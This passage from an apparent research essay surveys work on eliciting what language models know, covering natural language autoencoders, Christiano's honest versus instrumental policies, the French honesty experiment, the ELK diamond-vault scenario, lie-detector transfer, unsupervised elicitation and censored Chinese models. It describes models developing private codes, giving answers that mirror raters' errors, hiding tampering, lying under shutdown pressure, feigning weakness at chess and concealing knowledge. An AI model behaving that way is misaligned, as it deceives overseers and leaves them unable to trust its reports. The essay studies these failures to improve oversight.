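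This weakens the hope that a crude prior is enough, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues effectively used one. They first trained the describing model on readable summaries, then penalized it for drifting too far from that style. This kept the descriptions readable but did not make them true. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

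A human reader might prevent some of these failures. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports experiments on artificial data in which the two models developed private codes, false statements that the second model had learned to turn into the right activation. The codes mostly stopped working when Dingeto replaced the second model with one that had not trained with the first. In Christiano's scheme, the helper has to make sense to people who take its English at face value, which should make such codes harder to develop.

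People would probably still miss small errors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to compare true descriptions with false ones. The true description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of unrelated activations. Against fluent descriptions with one false claim, it won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. This resembles the case of the wrong glossary that trails by one bit. The reconstructor could also check each description against the real activation, which no human overseer could do.

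*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for Christiano's idea. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, another small open model, to infer a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the descriptions brought out knowledge that it had but did not report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims in the descriptions by having a judge reward true statements and penalize false ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Even when used briefly, this method needs a judge who can check claims against the text, and no such judge exists for Klingon.

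## Honest answers or predicted human answers

An alternative to building a helper is to fine-tune a model on questions people can answer and hope it also answers the rest honestly. Christiano had traditionally avoided this approach because he feared the model would learn to predict people's answers. He examined it closely in 2021. By then he also thought imitative generalization would run into many of the same difficulties.

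### Two policies that give the same answers

In Christiano's example, a model sees a few days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Its developers train it on human answers. The model could learn an honest policy, which puts what it knows into words, or an instrumental policy, which gives whatever answer its trainers would give or approve. As long as the trainers are right, both policies give the same answers and earn the same reward.

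Suppose the model can predict from a video that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, but people watching the same video would not suspect it. If asked what will happen to her, an honest model would mention the blackmail, while an instrumental model would leave it out because it predicts what people would answer. Likewise, an instrumental model trained on scholars' readings of Klingon would repeat their mistakes.

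One reader objected that people set up the training, so any "real" answer is still a human answer. Christiano granted that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but he thought imitating people was clearly different, since people can be mistaken or manipulated. If an intruder has entered a datacenter and edited the surveillance logs, "no one entered" is the wrong answer, even if every human reviewer would give it. This distinction seems right, and the cases that worry him don't need a more exact definition.

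Christiano used invented numbers to show why training might produce the instrumental policy. In his example, both policies need a trillion bits to describe the model's picture of the world. The honest policy needs another 10,000 bits for the rules that translate the model's concepts into English. The instrumental policy needs only 1,000 more, because the picture of the world already includes people and how they talk, so the model just has to look up what they would say. If each extra bit makes a model half as plausible, as in a simple prior, the honest policy starts out 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times less plausible than the instrumental one, and training on questions where the two policies agree doesn't change that ratio.

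Human errors give a model that predicts human answers an advantage over one that answers honestly. If a rater counts the chairs in a room and misses one that is hidden from view, training penalizes a model that reports the hidden chair and rewards one that predicts the rater's miscount. Christiano noted that even if this advantage is small, training will eventually select the predicting model if the dataset is large enough. More careful raters make fewer mistakes, but a model can learn to predict their answers too.

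Christiano's proposed fix was a model with two output "heads", one that answers honestly and one that predicts what people would say. The model is trained on the condition that the heads agree where people are right. The honest head's knowledge of language then helps to specify the model of people, which offsets the 10,000 bits needed to specify the honest head. He expected this, at best, to remove the bias against honesty. He called some of his assumptions "somewhat-heroic" and thought almost none of the specifics were likely to hold up.

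The bit counts are a reason to worry but not a forecast, because nobody has measured them in a real network and Christiano said he was not committed to simplicity as the right prior. He also did not expect the instrumental policy to be a problem for models like GPT-3. If such a model failed to be honest about new kinds of questions, he thought the cause would probably be more mundane and that researchers could study it right away.

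### The French experiment

In July 2021, Christiano proposed a way to do this in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. The proposal is the clearest documented use of the Klingon essay, since it links to the essay and reuses its setup. It replaces Klingon with French so that bilingual people can check the results.

The experiment starts with a model like GPT-3 that predicts both English and French text but has not seen a large set of translations. The developers fine-tune it to answer English questions about French sentences. They pretend that they can check only answers about grammar, using a textbook, and definitions, using a dictionary. They give the model no correct answers about tone, such as whether a writer seems angry or sad. The model has presumably learned something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word. The experiment tests whether its answers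 will reflect what it has learned.

Christiano drew this as a grid, an idea he took from a talk by the AI researcher John Schulman. A check mark means training has selected for the behavior.

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

Schulman had suggested that models may generalize better when they only have to fill in a missing cell of such a grid. Bilingual speakers grade this model's answers about tone to find out whether it does. Tone may be harder than grammar, so Christiano preferred to compare the model with another trained on correct answers about tone. He also suggested other ways to divide the questions, such as training a model on sentences up to an eighth-grade reading level and testing it on college-level ones, or training it on German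 and Spanish and testing it on French.

The middle row is there because Christiano guessed that training on grammar and definitions alone would not work. People who know no French can still recognize the right kind of answer. If they ask whether the author is angry or sad, they can see that pointing to a word that suggests sadness answers the question, while saying that "en colère" means "angry" does not. They can't tell whether the answer is correct, but developers can reward replies of the right kind. They can also ask about the same expression in several contexts and penalize inconsistent answers. The models that pass will either tell the truth or, as Christiano put it, have "learned how to bullshit effectively." Since they already have to tell the truth about grammar and definitions, the easiest thing to learn may be to tell the truth about tone too.

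Machine learning usually generalizes better from a thousand similar categories than from two, but Christiano wanted only three to five in total. He expected the real problem to have about four: questions that people can answer quickly, questions that take careful thought, questions where careful people make mistakes that only a very thorough analysis would catch, and questions that people never get right. A model would have to generalize to the last category after seeing only the other three.

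Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%, while one commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80%. They disagreed mostly about the plausibility training. The commenter expected it to make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, because a model could pass the checks at any level of accuracy. Christiano replied that staying coherent under many different checks takes a lot of work, so each new check rules out more ways of being wrong. The example of swapping the words for "hot" and "cold" supports both views, since some checks miss that error and others expose it.

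The result might also be hard to interpret. Another commenter imagined that a model trained only for plausibility would give coherent but wrong answers 17% of the time, compared with 10% for a model that had also seen correct answers. Christiano would have tentatively counted that gap as a negative result. But fine-tuning on correct answers about tone can also teach a model about tone, so the gap would not measure only honesty.

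Christiano's biggest worry was that the experiment might be too easy. People on the web honestly explain French far more often than they convincingly make things up about it, so a model could be honest by imitating what it has read. Imitation would not help with subjects that no human understands. He suggested that a better test would be a model that plays *StarCraft* and explains its games without having read anything about *StarCraft*. The same worry applies to the 2021 translation results with GPT-3.

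Nobody appears to have published results from the French experiment. It would take few resources to run today, but French is now an even weaker stand-in for Klingon, because current models have been trained on far more text about French and trained extensively to answer questions.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same conflict using an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible series of actions, and picks a series that leads to a video people like. Some actions would leave the video looking fine even though they replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have information about the tampering. The developers therefore train a "reporter" to answer questions using the predictor's internal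 calculations, starting with cases that people fully understand. They hope to get a "direct translator", which converts what the predictor has worked out into human concepts. They may instead get a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video. Both answer every training question correctly, but only the direct translator reports tampering that people can't detect. The report's discussion of related work credits researchers at MIRI with studying a similar problem much earlier, and does not mention the Klingon essay. The report builds on the two-headed proposal, but is best described as closely resembling the Klingon essay rather than building on it.

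### Training on some kinds of lies and testing on others

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) applied a design much like the French one to lie detection. They put open models in 12 settings that encourage lying, such as acting as a company's spokesperson or facing shutdown for playing chess too well. They then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to classify whether an assistant had lied, training on half of the types of lie and testing on the other half.

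The results are AUROC scores, the probability that a detector scores a random lie above a random truthful answer, so guessing gets 0.5. On the types of lie used in training, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning, and more varied training data did not help. The limited transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. A detector trained on models that denied being able to handle ASCII drawings also did well on models that pretended to be bad at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

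This fits Christiano's guess that training on a few categories would not be enough by itself. His plausibility training could not have helped either, because "yes" and "no" are both plausible answers to whether someone lied. But the evidence has weaknesses. An AI judge changed about a quarter of the original labels, and some lies may not involve any knowledge that the model could report. In one setting, a model picked a wrong answer because a star marked it, then gave an unrelated reason, and it may have had no access to the real one. By contrast, a model that uses tone to predict French at least has the relevant knowledge.

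The team had the facts and knew what pressure it had put on each model, so people could have known the answers here. That makes this case easier than the Klingon one, but detectors still failed to transfer.

### Labels from the model itself

Another option is to give the model no answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, using a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. They do not cite the Klingon essay, but their aim is very close to Christiano's. They want to draw out what a pre-trained model knows without relying on human judgment. They describe their method, which uses no human labels, as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization, a line of research from 2023 that uses weak human supervision to bring out a stronger model's abilities.

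The method starts with a pile of unlabeled claims, such as proposed answers to math problems, and looks for the set of true/false labels with the highest score

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled claims) − I

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability that the model gives to that label, given all the other claims and their labels. The sum is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model recognizes. Labeling every claim "true" would also be easy to predict, so the term I counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labeled true. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

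There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all. The algorithm typically starts with eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, but less often as the search goes on. The team then fine-tunes the model on the finished labels.

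Training models on their own labels worked well. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 90.9% accuracy after training on its own labels and 92.0% after training on the correct ones. A smaller Llama model that checked math solutions scored 77.0% with its own labels and 78.1% with the correct ones. In judging which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless, training on the model's own labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for labels from human raters. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained without human labels. On average it matched an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

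The test most relevant to Klingon used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. Five people could tell which was which 60% of the time. The model trained on its own labels was right about 80% of the time, as good as one trained on the correct answers. So the method brought out knowledge that the raters lacked. But the bloggers had stated their gender, so the team could grade the results. People also already knew the answers for the math problems and misconceptions.

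A set of labels, like a translation, can be coherent and still wrong. Labels for what most people believe would also follow a single pattern, so the score alone does not favor the honest policy over the instrumental one. The TruthfulQA result is somewhat reassuring, because a model that repeated popular beliefs would have done badly. But the model has probably read many of the corrections experts have written for those misconceptions, and no such corrections exist for a mistake that everyone makes.

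The team also built a task that the method was sure to fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than chance, since its concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The method can find only concepts that are already salient, or prominent, in the model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also point out in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that the method does not work with long inputs, because many labeled examples have to fit into the prompt. This would be a problem for Klingon if the meaning of a word depends on long passages.

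*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports that the method's labels did as well as correct ones on four datasets. One used survey questions about opinions in different countries, so the answers had again already been recorded. The method's labels scored 71.7% there, against 71.2% for correct labels. But the method did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and it made predictions for Brazil worse.

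### When something is easier to notice than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when a dataset contains a pattern more prominent than truth. Instead of Wen's method, they used a related one that takes less compute and repeatedly prompts a model with its own earlier labels. They also tested several methods that look for a "true" direction in the model's activations.

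In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem after reading that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. In another, it had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. All but one type of method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The effect is close to that of the instrumental policy, although the models may just have picked up the most obvious pattern without predicting anyone's approval.

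The methods were also overconfident. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political value judgments, which have no objectively correct answer. Every method was about equally confident about both, though a good one would have been confident only about the math. Christiano wanted a model that shows the reader when its interpretation of a word is uncertain, and these methods would not provide one.

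People noticed the failures only because they already knew the right answers to the math problems and factual claims. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use, where nobody knows the answers, a method could fail without anyone noticing. For Klingon, the labels might reflect how formal a sentence is, or how an English speaker would expect an alien to talk, and still look as coherent as correct ones.

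### Models trained to hide what they know

In all these tests, the model had no particular reason to hide the answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models that their developers had trained to avoid politically sensitive subjects. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often refuse to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, or answer them falsely, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the relevant knowledge.

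The team wrote 90 test questions and used an uncensored model to collect more than 1,500 facts that good answers might contain. They tried to get two Qwen3 models to state those facts. One method was to fine-tune the models on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, such as an assistant admitting it had deceived someone. In the smaller model, this raised the share of facts stated across ten answers per question from 26% to 73%. The training examples contained none of these facts, so the model must already have known them.

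The French experiment was meant to look for this kind of transfer, and the effect is large. But some of it may have little to do with honesty, since fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made answers more truthful, perhaps because it weakened the censorship. Another effective method skipped the chat format and had the model continue a document in which a "Chinese AI" gives the official answer and an "Unbiased AI" is about to give its own. Methods that worked well on Qwen3 also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed every false answer.

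The models were also good at spotting their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, the censored model judged the answer's truthfulness almost as well as an uncensored model did. Hopkins and colleagues similarly found that models were better at detecting lies when the question was about another AI.

People outside China could easily have known the answers, and the models probably learned them from those people's writing. The models could already state these facts in plain language, and training had only taught them to do so less often. But a model fluent in Klingon may never have learned to explain the language in English, so weakening a habit of concealment would not be enough to make it explain.
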